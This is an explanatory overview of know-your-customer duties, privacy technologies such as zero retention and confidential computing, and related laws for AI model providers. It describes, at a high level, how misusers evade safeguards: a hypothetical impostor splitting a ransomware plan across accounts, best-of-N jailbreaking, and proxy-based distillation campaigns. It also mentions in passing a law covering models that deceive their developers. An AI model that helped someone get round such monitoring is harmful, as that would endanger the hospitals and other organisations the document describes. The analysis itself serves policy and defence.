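# Know-your-customer duties and private inference for AI model providers

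## What providers are asked to know, and what private inference hides

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties require a business to verify who its customers are, watch for suspicious use and report it. The term also covers businesses that do these things voluntarily. Private inference means running an AI model on a user's prompt so that the company running it cannot read the prompt or the answer. KYC began in banking, and private inference came out of cryptography and chip design, but both now matter to companies that sell access to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Governments increasingly want these companies to know who uses their models and for what, while hospitals, banks and law firms want assurance that nobody at the company can see what they type. In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both extended their identity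 checks and introduced products that keep their own staff from seeing business customers' text.

### KYC in banking

American KYC dates back to the Currency and Foreign Transactions Reporting Act of 1970, which, with its later amendments, is known as the Bank Secrecy Act. Despite its name, the act lets the Treasury require banks to keep records and file reports that investigators can use. *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), a rule from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), sets out the modern version of a bank's duties. In short, a bank has to take four steps.

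1. Identify the customer. Where the customer is a company, the bank must also learn who its beneficial owners are, meaning the people who own or control it. Otherwise a shell company can open an account for someone whose name the bank never hears.
2. Verify the identity, typically against documents.
3. Monitor use. The bank draws up a customer risk profile when the account opens, a baseline of what this customer would normally do, and compares later activity with it. One of FinCEN's examples of a warning sign is a customer who starts making cross-border wire transfers for no apparent reason.
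4. Report suspicion to the authorities, in a suspicious activity report.

Official lists divide KYC into different elements. FinCEN treats identifying beneficial owners and understanding the purpose of the customer relationship as separate elements. *Consolidated KYC Risk Management*, from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, counted a customer acceptance policy and risk management among its four. But the lists agree that checking a customer's identity is only the first step. The Basel Committee's *Customer due diligence for banks* (2001), since superseded, already held that KYC goes beyond opening accounts and keeping records and includes "proactive account monitoring for suspicious activities". FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) treats monitoring and reporting as a single duty, in which the bank monitors in order to report.

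### A hospital and an impostor

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise discharge letters and draft replies to insurers. Its security team also uses the model to look for weak points in the hospital's own network. The hospital must keep its patients' data from the AI provider.

Now suppose an attacker opens an account with the same provider, posing as a supplier of software to clinics. The attacker has a registered company, a working website and a real person's passport. The attacker plans to break into hospital networks and hold the files to ransom, but never mentions this in a request. In one conversation, the attacker asks about known weaknesses in a common remote-access product. Days later, from a second account, the attacker asks what a particular security tool records. In a third conversation, the attacker asks for a script that copies large folders on a schedule. The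 hospital's security team might send any of these requests in an ordinary week.

The libertarian Cato Institute's essay *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* describes a tester working for a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware crew who type the same prompt to map a network's exposed services, with nothing in the prompt to distinguish them. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described to reporters how an attack can be split across conversations. In her example, reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in a later one.

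### The four steps at a model provider

A provider can easily record a company name for both the hospital and the impostor. It is harder to find out who stands behind the account, because a provider's direct customer is often a firm whose own staff or users write the prompts. An American proposal of January 2024 would have applied the banks' approach to cloud companies, which rent out computing power. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), these companies would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and to identify beneficial owners as well as account holders. The proposal's reporting requirement concerned foreigners who rent servers to train large models, and did not cover people who only send prompts to a finished model.

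Some providers already verify some users' identities. Under a privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic may ask a user for a scan of a passport or driver's license, a selfie and a facial geometry template, which an outside firm called Persona checks. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that this applies to a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), a Chinese overview of the new checks, interprets the policy more broadly and expects it to cover people who use AI agents for complex tasks. It also reports that OpenAI requires an identity document from organisations that use its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, and that each document can verify only one organisation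 in 90 days. This makes it harder to open accounts in bulk for resale, but an impostor with one genuine passport can still pass the check.

The analogy with banking is weaker for monitoring. A bank already has to handle the sum, date and parties of a transfer in order to move the money. To monitor a customer's use of a language model, a person or program must read the text the customer and the model exchange, which for the hospital is the patient's record.

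OpenAI notes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that the law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Reporting duties for other kinds of misuse vary by jurisdiction, and a provider may sanction the user, for example by closing the account, well before making any report.

The Cato Institute's essay questions whether applying bank-style reporting rules to AI providers would be worth it. For a single year of American bank reporting, it cites $59 billion in compliance costs, 28 million reports and 275 IRS investigations. The last figure covers only the IRS, so it shows little about how other investigators used the reports. The essay's point about evasion is harder to answer. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who wanted to avoid a report began splitting their deposits into smaller sums, a practice called "structuring" that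 Congress then made a crime. The impostor's divided attack does the same with prompts. The essay argues that this is cheaper and harder to spot than structuring deposits, since the pieces can go to different accounts, different providers, or open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Even so, the essay accepts KYC where a company gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

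### Four kinds of fact

"Knowing the customer" covers things that a provider can learn separately, and a privacy technology may hide some of them and leave the rest visible.

One is identity, meaning which person or organisation holds the account. Attribution, which means linking a particular use of a model to an identified person or organisation, also requires a record that ties the request to the account. Stolen credentials can defeat attribution even when the provider has verified the account holder correctly. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic reports misuse that involved stolen credentials of its business customers. Had the impostor stolen the hospital's password instead of founding a company, every identity check would have passed.

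Attributes are facts about a customer that do not identify them, such as being an adult, being in a certain country or holding a medical licence. Providers often need only these. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI's age check uses a model to predict from behaviour whether a user is a minor; an adult misclassified as a minor can prove their age with a document and a live selfie, and OpenAI receives only the conclusion that they are an adult. Anonymous credentials go further. They are cryptographic tokens that prove a fact about the holder, such as "verified adult", without identifying the holder.

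Providers also judge the content of individual requests with a misuse classifier, a program, usually a small model, that decides whether a prompt or answer suggests prohibited use. A classifier can recognize a plain request for working ransomware from that request alone.

The pattern across a series of requests is a separate fact, and the impostor's plan depends on it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's refusals. Each variation may look like an oddly worded question, and only the whole set is suspicious. Detecting the attack therefore requires a record of earlier requests, which the hospital does not want the provider to have.

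### The ladder of privacy promises

Providers make four broad kinds of promise about customers' text. The list below orders them by how much they keep from the provider's staff and shows what the provider can still learn under each.

| Promise | Identity | Attributes | One request | A series of requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logging | Yes | Yes | Yes; staff can get access to the text | Yes |
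| Zero data retention | Yes | Yes | Software judges it in passing; the text is then gone | Very little beyond past alerts and volume of use |
| Storage under customer-held keys | Yes | Yes | Software judges it; staff cannot read the stored text | Software can compare stored requests; the provider gets an alert at most |
| Private inference | Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless a check inside the protected hardware sends an alert | Volume and timing, plus any such alert |

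The first two columns never change because all four promises are about text. A customer who wants them still has an account, a contract and a bill, and hiding who sent a request requires separate systems. The stronger promises go to the customers that providers know better. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* offers control over retention to "qualifying organizations", and Axios notes that zero retention is not available on ChatGPT's consumer plans, including paid ones.

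With ordinary logging, the provider stores prompts and answers in a form it can read, but providers vary greatly in how much they read. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises an investigation by the news site 404 Media, describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors reading excerpts of real ChatGPT conversations to improve the chatbot's style. The contractors see no usernames, and a filter first strips names and addresses, though OpenAI concedes that it can miss unusual identifying details. Anthropic's logging for its most capable models, in force for business customers since June 2026, is much tighter. It keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, gives approved reviewers access only through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Both are still ordinary logging, because the company can open the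 text it holds. This is true even if a provider encrypts its disks, as long as it keeps the keys.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. The provider still processes them unencrypted and runs classifiers on them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes the provider as analysing the text and then discarding it. OpenAI makes one exception, for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review. For the hospital, ZDR removes the store of patient records that a thief, a court or a curious employee might get into. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says that privacy rules prevented healthcare providers and other regulated firms from adopting models that came with compulsory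 storage. OpenAI makes the weaker claim that such storage conflicts with many organisations' security obligations or commitments.

Zero data retention (ZDR) also helps an impostor, because the classifier checks each request without seeing the others. Anthropic therefore withdrew ZDR from most business users of its strongest models in June 2026. The company expected the decision to be unpopular, according to Axios, but called it essential for defending against attacks that span several requests. It has since let eligible customers use ZDR again until a replacement is ready.

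Another kind of promise relies on customer-held keys, which are encryption keys that only the customer controls, so the provider cannot read stored content. The content may be stored in the customer's own cloud account or on the provider's machines. In one respect this is a step back from ZDR, because a record of the conversations exists again. In exchange, the customer controls who opens that record, and the provider can run automated checks over weeks of traffic. These checks send the provider a safety signal, a short, predefined message, in place of the content. In OpenAI's version, the company sees only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the full alert.

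According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff take over from there. The hospital would want this if a thief were using its account. But if the customer is the impostor, an alert sent only to the customer warns the impostor.

Encryption keys protect stored text, but the text must be decrypted for a model to answer it or a program to check it. Private inference keeps the text protected during this step by using confidential computing, which processes data inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor whose memory the hardware shields from the machine's operator. Customers also need some evidence that the TEE is running the right software. The hardware therefore computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the software and settings loaded into the TEE, and signs a report of it that others can check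 remotely. This process is called remote attestation. A provider may also publish its measurements in a transparency log, a public, append-only record that makes later alteration detectable.

Private inference is still mostly a prospect for OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of businesses, in which prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them. A Russian news item, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), likens the approach to the one Apple uses for Siri requests sent to the cloud, and adds that OpenAI has given no date for a wider release.

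OpenAI sells private inference together with an automated misuse check. Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can improve both safety and privacy, which people wrongly treat as a trade-off. Much of that depends on the misuse check. With private inference and no check inside the hardware, the provider's file on the impostor would hold a company registration, a verified passport, a country, a payment card and a count of requests, much like its file on the hospital.

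## What the law requires providers to identify, record and report

The provider chose to collect most of that file. American law has no general requirement that companies selling access to language models check their customers the way banks must. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, a think-tank essay from the summer of 2026, calls the American approach "company-first", meaning that each company decides which customers get access and which ones threaten national security.

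Existing duties are narrower than KYC. Some require a provider to find out a user's age. Others apply only when the provider comes across a particular kind of illegal image, or when a model has contributed to deaths. Outside China, hardly any require attribution, and several had not yet taken effect in December 2026.

### Identity and the cloud

The closest American attempt at bank-style KYC for AI is still the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for cloud companies. The proposal was based on two executive orders. In January 2021, President Trump told the department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Hackers linked to Russia had recently got into American government networks in the SolarWinds breach, partly by hijacking cloud services. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a concern about foreigners training powerful models on rented servers.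 Both orders relied on the International Economic Emergency Powers Act, a 1970s law that gives presidents broad emergency powers and also underlies American sanctions. Allison and Triolo noted that some legal scholars already thought presidents overused the act, and that a successful court challenge could weaken the sanctions system too.

A cloud company's report on a foreign customer's training run would have covered the expected computing power, the start and end dates, the model and the customer's cybersecurity practices, including past breaches. The company would also have had to report on foreign customers of its resellers. The department could then have ordered the company to close the account or refuse to open it. A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses, but Allison and Triolo expected it to rely on the customer, who could lie, for much of the rest.

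The department had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the order behind the training reports, but the proposed requirement to verify foreign customers kept its legal basis because it rests on a separate 2021 order. Eighteen months later, the Atlantic Council was still recommending that Washington extend "Know Your Vendor" and beneficial-ownership requirements to AI resellers and business customers, which suggests that no rule yet covered them.

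Shortly before the proposal came out, Egan and Heim (2023) argued in the paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the US government should make companies that rent out computing power verify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and a cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government cannot easily recall a chip once a buyer abroad has it. A KYC scheme would also close a gap in export controls, because a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them. Egan and Heim wanted the duty to apply only above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time, so that ordinary customers would not notice it.

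It is less clear whether know-your-customer (KYC) duties carry over from training models to running them. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, Ansari (2026) accepts that the same cloud companies do both and could in principle keep the same records. But a customer who trains a large model is easy to identify and commits to a long job, while requests to a finished model are tiny and extremely numerous, and many come from programs. According to Ansari, nobody has yet worked out how KYC would operate under those conditions.

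Existing rules based on computing power have the same limitation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and Executive Order 14110 required reports above 10^26. Ansari points out that neither threshold counts the computing power used to run the model afterwards. The impostor from the previous section never trains a model, so both Egan and Heim's scheme and the Commerce proposal would have missed the attack.

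### Nationality and ownership

In June 2026, the US government issued a directive to Anthropic that restricted access to its models based on users' nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the directive suspended access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities.

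To comply, a provider would have needed to know the nationality of everyone using the two models. Anthropic instead switched the models off for all customers. Sorting users would have been hard, according to National Law Review, because people may reach a model through an internal tool, a sales platform or an automated agent that passes on their request without their knowledge. If the hospital had built its letter-writing tool on Fable 5, Anthropic would have seen one business account, and only the hospital would have known which of its doctors held foreign passports.

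The government lifted the restrictions, and access returned on 1 July. The directive was in force for less than three weeks, which left no time to build anything, so the episode is weak evidence of what a lasting rule would look like. It does show what happens when a government suddenly demands an attribute that a provider has never collected.

Knowing who owns a customer does not always oblige a provider to refuse service. An Atlantic Council essay cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the list restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and export controls on AI do not extend to subsidiaries. The essay compares this with the spyware trade, where vendors set up subsidiaries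 in one country after another to get around restrictions. It recommends that AI export policy track the officers and owners of restricted firms, so that they cannot avoid restrictions by forming a new company.

### Age

Lawmakers have focused on users' age more than any other attribute. On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of child safety bills that included SB 1119. Legislators named the bill Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). His parents are suing OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill.

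SB 1119 covers companion chatbots, which it defines, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer service bots. It also excludes chatbots that an employer offers only to its own staff, which would exempt the hospital.

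The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires the operator of a companion chatbot either to determine each user's age or to treat every user as a child. Operators determine age mainly through a second California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) contains that act's latest amendments.

1. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of the device's main user.
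2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
3. When the user downloads and launches an app, the developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. From then on, the law treats the developer as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal.

Under the act, an operating system may send only the minimum information needed, developers may not pass the signal on for other purposes, and nobody may request it unless a law requires them to. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis for legislators, calls the signal "non-identifying". The act doesn't require anyone to check the birth date, so a child who sets up a device as an adult gets an adult's signal.

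A developer must, however, override the signal if it has clear and convincing information that the user's age is different. The act's examples concern ages that account holders have shared with the developer. A user might also reveal an age in conversation, and a provider that stores readable conversations has more chances to come across it than one that runs private inference. The law does not require any provider to search for this information.

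The other option is to treat everyone as a child, which requires no knowledge of age. By default, the chatbot then cannot carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and it must limit each user to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. The operator may not loosen these settings until it actually knows that the user is an adult. A company could run a chatbot this way while knowing little about its users except how long each has been chatting. Few companies will want to impose these limits on paying adults, so the law gives them a commercial reason to learn users' ages without strictly requiring it.

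Colorado's HB 26-1263 requires operators of conversational AI services to estimate users' ages by reasonable or accepted methods and to report annually to the state's attorney general, according to a catalogue of state laws on the legal news site Mondaq.

Congress is considering a much stricter version, the GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved on 30 April 2026. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*, the bill would ban minors from AI companions and require everyone who uses any AI chatbot, except narrow-purpose tools, to open an account and prove their age. Companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners did so. A typed birth date, the method California's system relies on, would not be enough. Acceptable proof would include a government identity document or another commercially reasonable method that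 reliably separates adults from minors.

The GUARD Act therefore aims to establish whether a user is an adult, but the checks will often reveal who the user is. To limit this risk, the bill would let companies collect only the data they need for the check. They would have to encrypt it in transit and delete it once they no longer reasonably needed it, and could not share or sell it. A provider could hire an outside firm to do the checking but would remain liable for the result. IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026), which gives the committee vote as 22–0, reports two further objections. Parents could not approve access for their own children, and an adult wrongly marked as a minor would have no clear way to appeal.

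The CHATBOT Act, a rival bill from Republican Ted Cruz, Democrat Brian Schatz and others, would have parents manage children's access through "family accounts". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Introduces Bills Targeting Kids’ AI Safety and Literacy* (2026), parents could also monitor their children's conversations with chatbots. Someone would then have to keep a readable record of those conversations, though not necessarily the provider.

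### Content that triggers a duty

The oldest reporting duty that US law places on online services concerns child sexual abuse material. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires a service that gains actual knowledge of apparent such material to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit, runs the tipline and makes the reports available to police. The service must preserve what it reported for a year.

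The section expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material, so the duty to report begins only when a provider finds out about it. The provider may also decide whether a report includes details that identify the user, such as an email or internet address. Most large services do scan for the material and include such details, though the statute requires neither. A provider that cannot read its customers' prompts will seldom gain the knowledge that triggers the duty, and offering private inference does not by itself violate the section.

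California's SB 1119 adds a duty to keep certain conversations. It applies to companion chatbots that admit children, and it starts on 1 July 2027. If the operator decides that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must do at least one of two things:

- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm; or
- give the child a quick way to reach a crisis helpline from the device.

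The operator must keep any record of the relevant conversations in a usable form for at least three years if it has notified a parent, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. It may not delete the account during that time. It must also notify a parent if it can and has not already done so.

SB 1119 does not require the operator to call the police. It requires operators to preserve "any record" that exists, but not to create one. An operator that never stores conversations might have nothing to preserve, although a court could look unfavorably on a company that designed its service for that purpose. The helpline option suits private inference well, because software on the child's device or inside protected hardware could offer the link without anyone at the company learning of it. Notifying a parent requires at least a signal that identifies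 the account.

A related California duty requires reporting without identifying users. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1119. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which publishes the data. They may not include identifiers or personal information about users, according to another California Legislature analysis, so a provider could meet this duty by counting referrals.

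### China's combined duty

China comes much closer to requiring providers to attribute use. Its provisions on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text and dialogue as well as images and voices, have been in force since January 2023. They require providers to verify users' real identities, for instance by mobile phone number, identity card number or company registration code. Providers must also review what users type and what the model produces, by software or by hand. When they find illegal or harmful content, they must keep records, report to the authorities and act against the user, with measures ranging from a warning to closing the account.

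China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, also require providers of services offered to the public to report users who break the law. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but the Interim Measures forbid providers from unlawfully keeping prompts and usage records that could identify a user.

The same set of duties thus covers identity, content and reporting. Private inference with no check inside the protected hardware would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to review inputs. A check that sent the provider an alert tied to a verified account might come closer to meeting that requirement, if the regulator accepted software that the provider could not inspect.

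### Patterns of use

No American statute in force requires a model provider to look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests, which is the core of a bank's monitoring duty. The closest official text is advice about distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's answers.

The scale of the alleged copying explains the interest. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told a Senate committee in 2026 that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach over several months, so a provider that looked at each account separately might miss what the accounts had in common.

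In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an advisory that accuses six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The companies allegedly route requests through proxies called "transfer stations", switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one, and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. Some intermediaries also obscure the data that would show where a request came from. These practices prevent attribution, much as stolen credentials do.

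The agencies recommend that providers look for unusual prompts, accounts and networks. They suggest comparing a subscription's price with its usage, and watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and accounts with the throughput of a large firm. They also recommend that providers, cloud companies and resellers share their findings, because the campaigns spread their traffic across several of them. Providers can still check for all three usage signs under private inference, because these depend on volume and timing. Detecting unusual prompts requires access to the text or a check inside the hardware.

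All of this is advice, and the bills on the subject would put the main burden on the US government. A House bill by the Republican Bill Huizenga, described in ITnews' *Конгрес готує санкції проти китайських компаній за крадіжку ШІ-моделей*, would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian companies that copy models this way and put them on the Commerce Department's blacklist. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass such a law.

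### Incidents and logs

Incident rules require providers to report when something has gone badly wrong with a model, but they contain little about its users. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Mondaq's catalogue, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

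The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not have to name the user. The definition of a qualifying event is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers stolen model weights or loss of control over a model where someone is hurt, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A ransomware attack on one hospital, planned with a chatbot's help, would probably not qualify.

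New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Its definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health and the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack that shut down a hospital could qualify if someone could show that the model had directly or indirectly led to the harm. Proving that link might well depend on whether anyone had kept the attacker's prompts.

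The EU Act's log-keeping rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or sorts emergency patients, and did not yet apply in December 2026. These systems must automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system works, but this is not a duty to store conversations. The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model normally carries the provider's duty. The hospital's discharge letters would probably not count as high-risk, though an emergency triage tool would.

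Federal law may change the US requirements. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes the Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026 that would require advanced AI developers nationwide to report incidents. A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws, which could eliminate some of the state duties described here.

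### The duties compared

The table sorts the rules by the information each one requires. Only the Commerce proposal is limited to cloud companies and their resellers. The others apply to model providers, at least when they run the kind of service described.

| Fact demanded | Rule | Who must comply | Trigger | Records and recipient | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Commerce Department cloud proposal | Cloud companies and resellers only | Opening an account; a foreign customer training a large model | Customer file; training reports to the department | Proposed in 2024; order behind the training reports revoked in 2025 |
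| Identity | China's deep synthesis provisions | Model providers | A user registering | Verified phone or identity number; network logs for at least six months under the Cybersecurity Law | In force |
| Attribute (nationality) | US export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Any use by a foreign national | None specified publicly | Lifted by 1 July 2026 |
| Attribute (age) | California's Digital Age Assurance Act | Operating systems, app stores and app developers, including those of chatbot apps | Device setup; download and launch of an app | Age bracket, sent to the app | Starts 1 January 2027 |
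| Attribute (age) | SB 1119, age rule | Companion chatbot operators | Any user, unless all users get child protections | Age bracket or other age determination, held by the operator | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Attribute (age) | Colorado HB 26-1263 | Conversational AI operators | Any user | Estimated age; annual report to the attorney general | Enacted |
| Attribute (age) | GUARD Act | Chatbot companies | Any account | Proof of age, deleted when no longer reasonably needed | Bill; passed committee in April 2026 |
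| Content | Section 2258A | Online services, including model providers | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material | Reported content kept for a year; report to the CyberTipline | In force |
| Content | SB 1119, preservation rule | Companion chatbots open to children | Parent notified of a threat, or known death or serious self-harm | Conversation records kept for at least three years by the operator | Starts 1 July 2027 |
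| Content | China's deep synthesis provisions and Interim Measures | Model providers | Illegal content or illegal use | Records kept; report to the authorities | In force |
| Pattern of use | NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | American AI companies | Signs of distillation | Pooled among companies and government | Advice only |
| Incident | California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | In force |
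| Incident | New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incident | Report to the state within 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Incident | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Model providers | Serious incident | Documentation; report to the AI Office without undue delay | In force |
| Incident | EU AI Act, high-risk logs | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Operation of the system | Event logs for at least six months, kept by whoever controls them | Not yet applicable |
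| Incident | Frontier Act | Advanced AI developers | Incidents | Incident reports | Bill |

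## Where these duties conflict with privacy and encryption law

The more of a customer's text a duty requires the provider to be able to read, the more it conflicts with private inference. Some duties require only the customer's identity. Others begin when the provider learns of something, such as an illegal image. Monitoring duties require the provider to look for misuse, preservation duties to keep text, and disclosure duties to hand it over. Each kind of duty has different effects on the hospital with its discharge letters and the impostor posing as a supplier of clinic software.

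### The laws that protect the text

If the hospital is in the EU, its letters come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Britain kept a very similar version after it left the EU. Three of the GDPR's requirements affect what a model provider may hold.

- Data minimisation. An organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A related rule limits how long it may keep the data in identifiable form.
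- Data protection by design and by default. The organisation must build these limits into its systems, so a written policy alone is not enough.
- Security. Protections must match the risk, and the regulation lists encryption as an example.

None of these rules obliges a provider to offer private inference, and short retention with strict access controls may be enough. But the rules on design and security require organisations to consider the state of the art. As confidential computing becomes cheaper and more common, a provider will find it harder to justify to a regulator why its staff can still read a hospital's letters.

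The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation, which is how European banks can run KYC checks. The obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so an American rule requiring providers to keep prompts would not count. A provider that applied such a rule to a European hospital would need another legal basis, and health data would have to meet a stricter test. A provider normally processes the hospital's prompts on the hospital's instructions, but if it reads them for its own misuse checks, it becomes responsible for that use in its own right.

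American federal law has no general equivalent. Health privacy law binds hospitals and any suppliers that handle their patient records, but it permits court-ordered disclosures. The closest protection for prompts in general is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts disclosure but not collection. Companies that offer communication or computing services to the public may not reveal the content of customers' communications, with exceptions that include the user's consent, reports of child sexual abuse material, and emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Police generally need a warrant to get content. Names, payment details and connection records have weaker protection, and investigators can get many of them with a subpoena.

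Congress wrote the act long before chatbots existed, but Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it covers both prompts and answers. For more than 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end, and they have treated search queries as content. She adds that a federal agent cited the act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, but says he may have just copied his usual template.

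In 2024, a California appeals court held that the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosure did not apply to Snap and Meta because they use customers' content for their own business purposes. The state's supreme court agreed to review the ruling. If that reasoning survives, prompts may have less legal protection when a provider reads them for its own ends, so a provider that cannot read them would have a better claim to that protection.

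### Duties that need only identity

When a hospital opens an account, the provider can collect all the identity information that the Commerce Department's cloud proposal would require. The provider doesn't need to read any discharge letters to do this, so a duty of this kind barely conflicts with private inference.

The limited friction concerns who receives customers' records. Allison and Triolo reported that a group of French AI experts had warned President Macron that the American plan raised privacy and trade-secret concerns. They also thought the plan might help EU activists challenge the legal basis for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

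The conflict grows if a rule requires providers to attribute use to individuals. If the customer is a hospital, requiring the provider to record every doctor's name would duplicate information the hospital already holds, which is hard to reconcile with data minimisation. It would also do little to stop an impostor who has a real passport.

### Duties that begin with knowledge

The American duty to report child sexual abuse material applies only once a provider has actual knowledge, so a provider that cannot read prompts will usually have nothing to report. It is unclear whether a court would treat this inability as wilful blindness, meaning deliberate ignorance that the law counts as knowledge.

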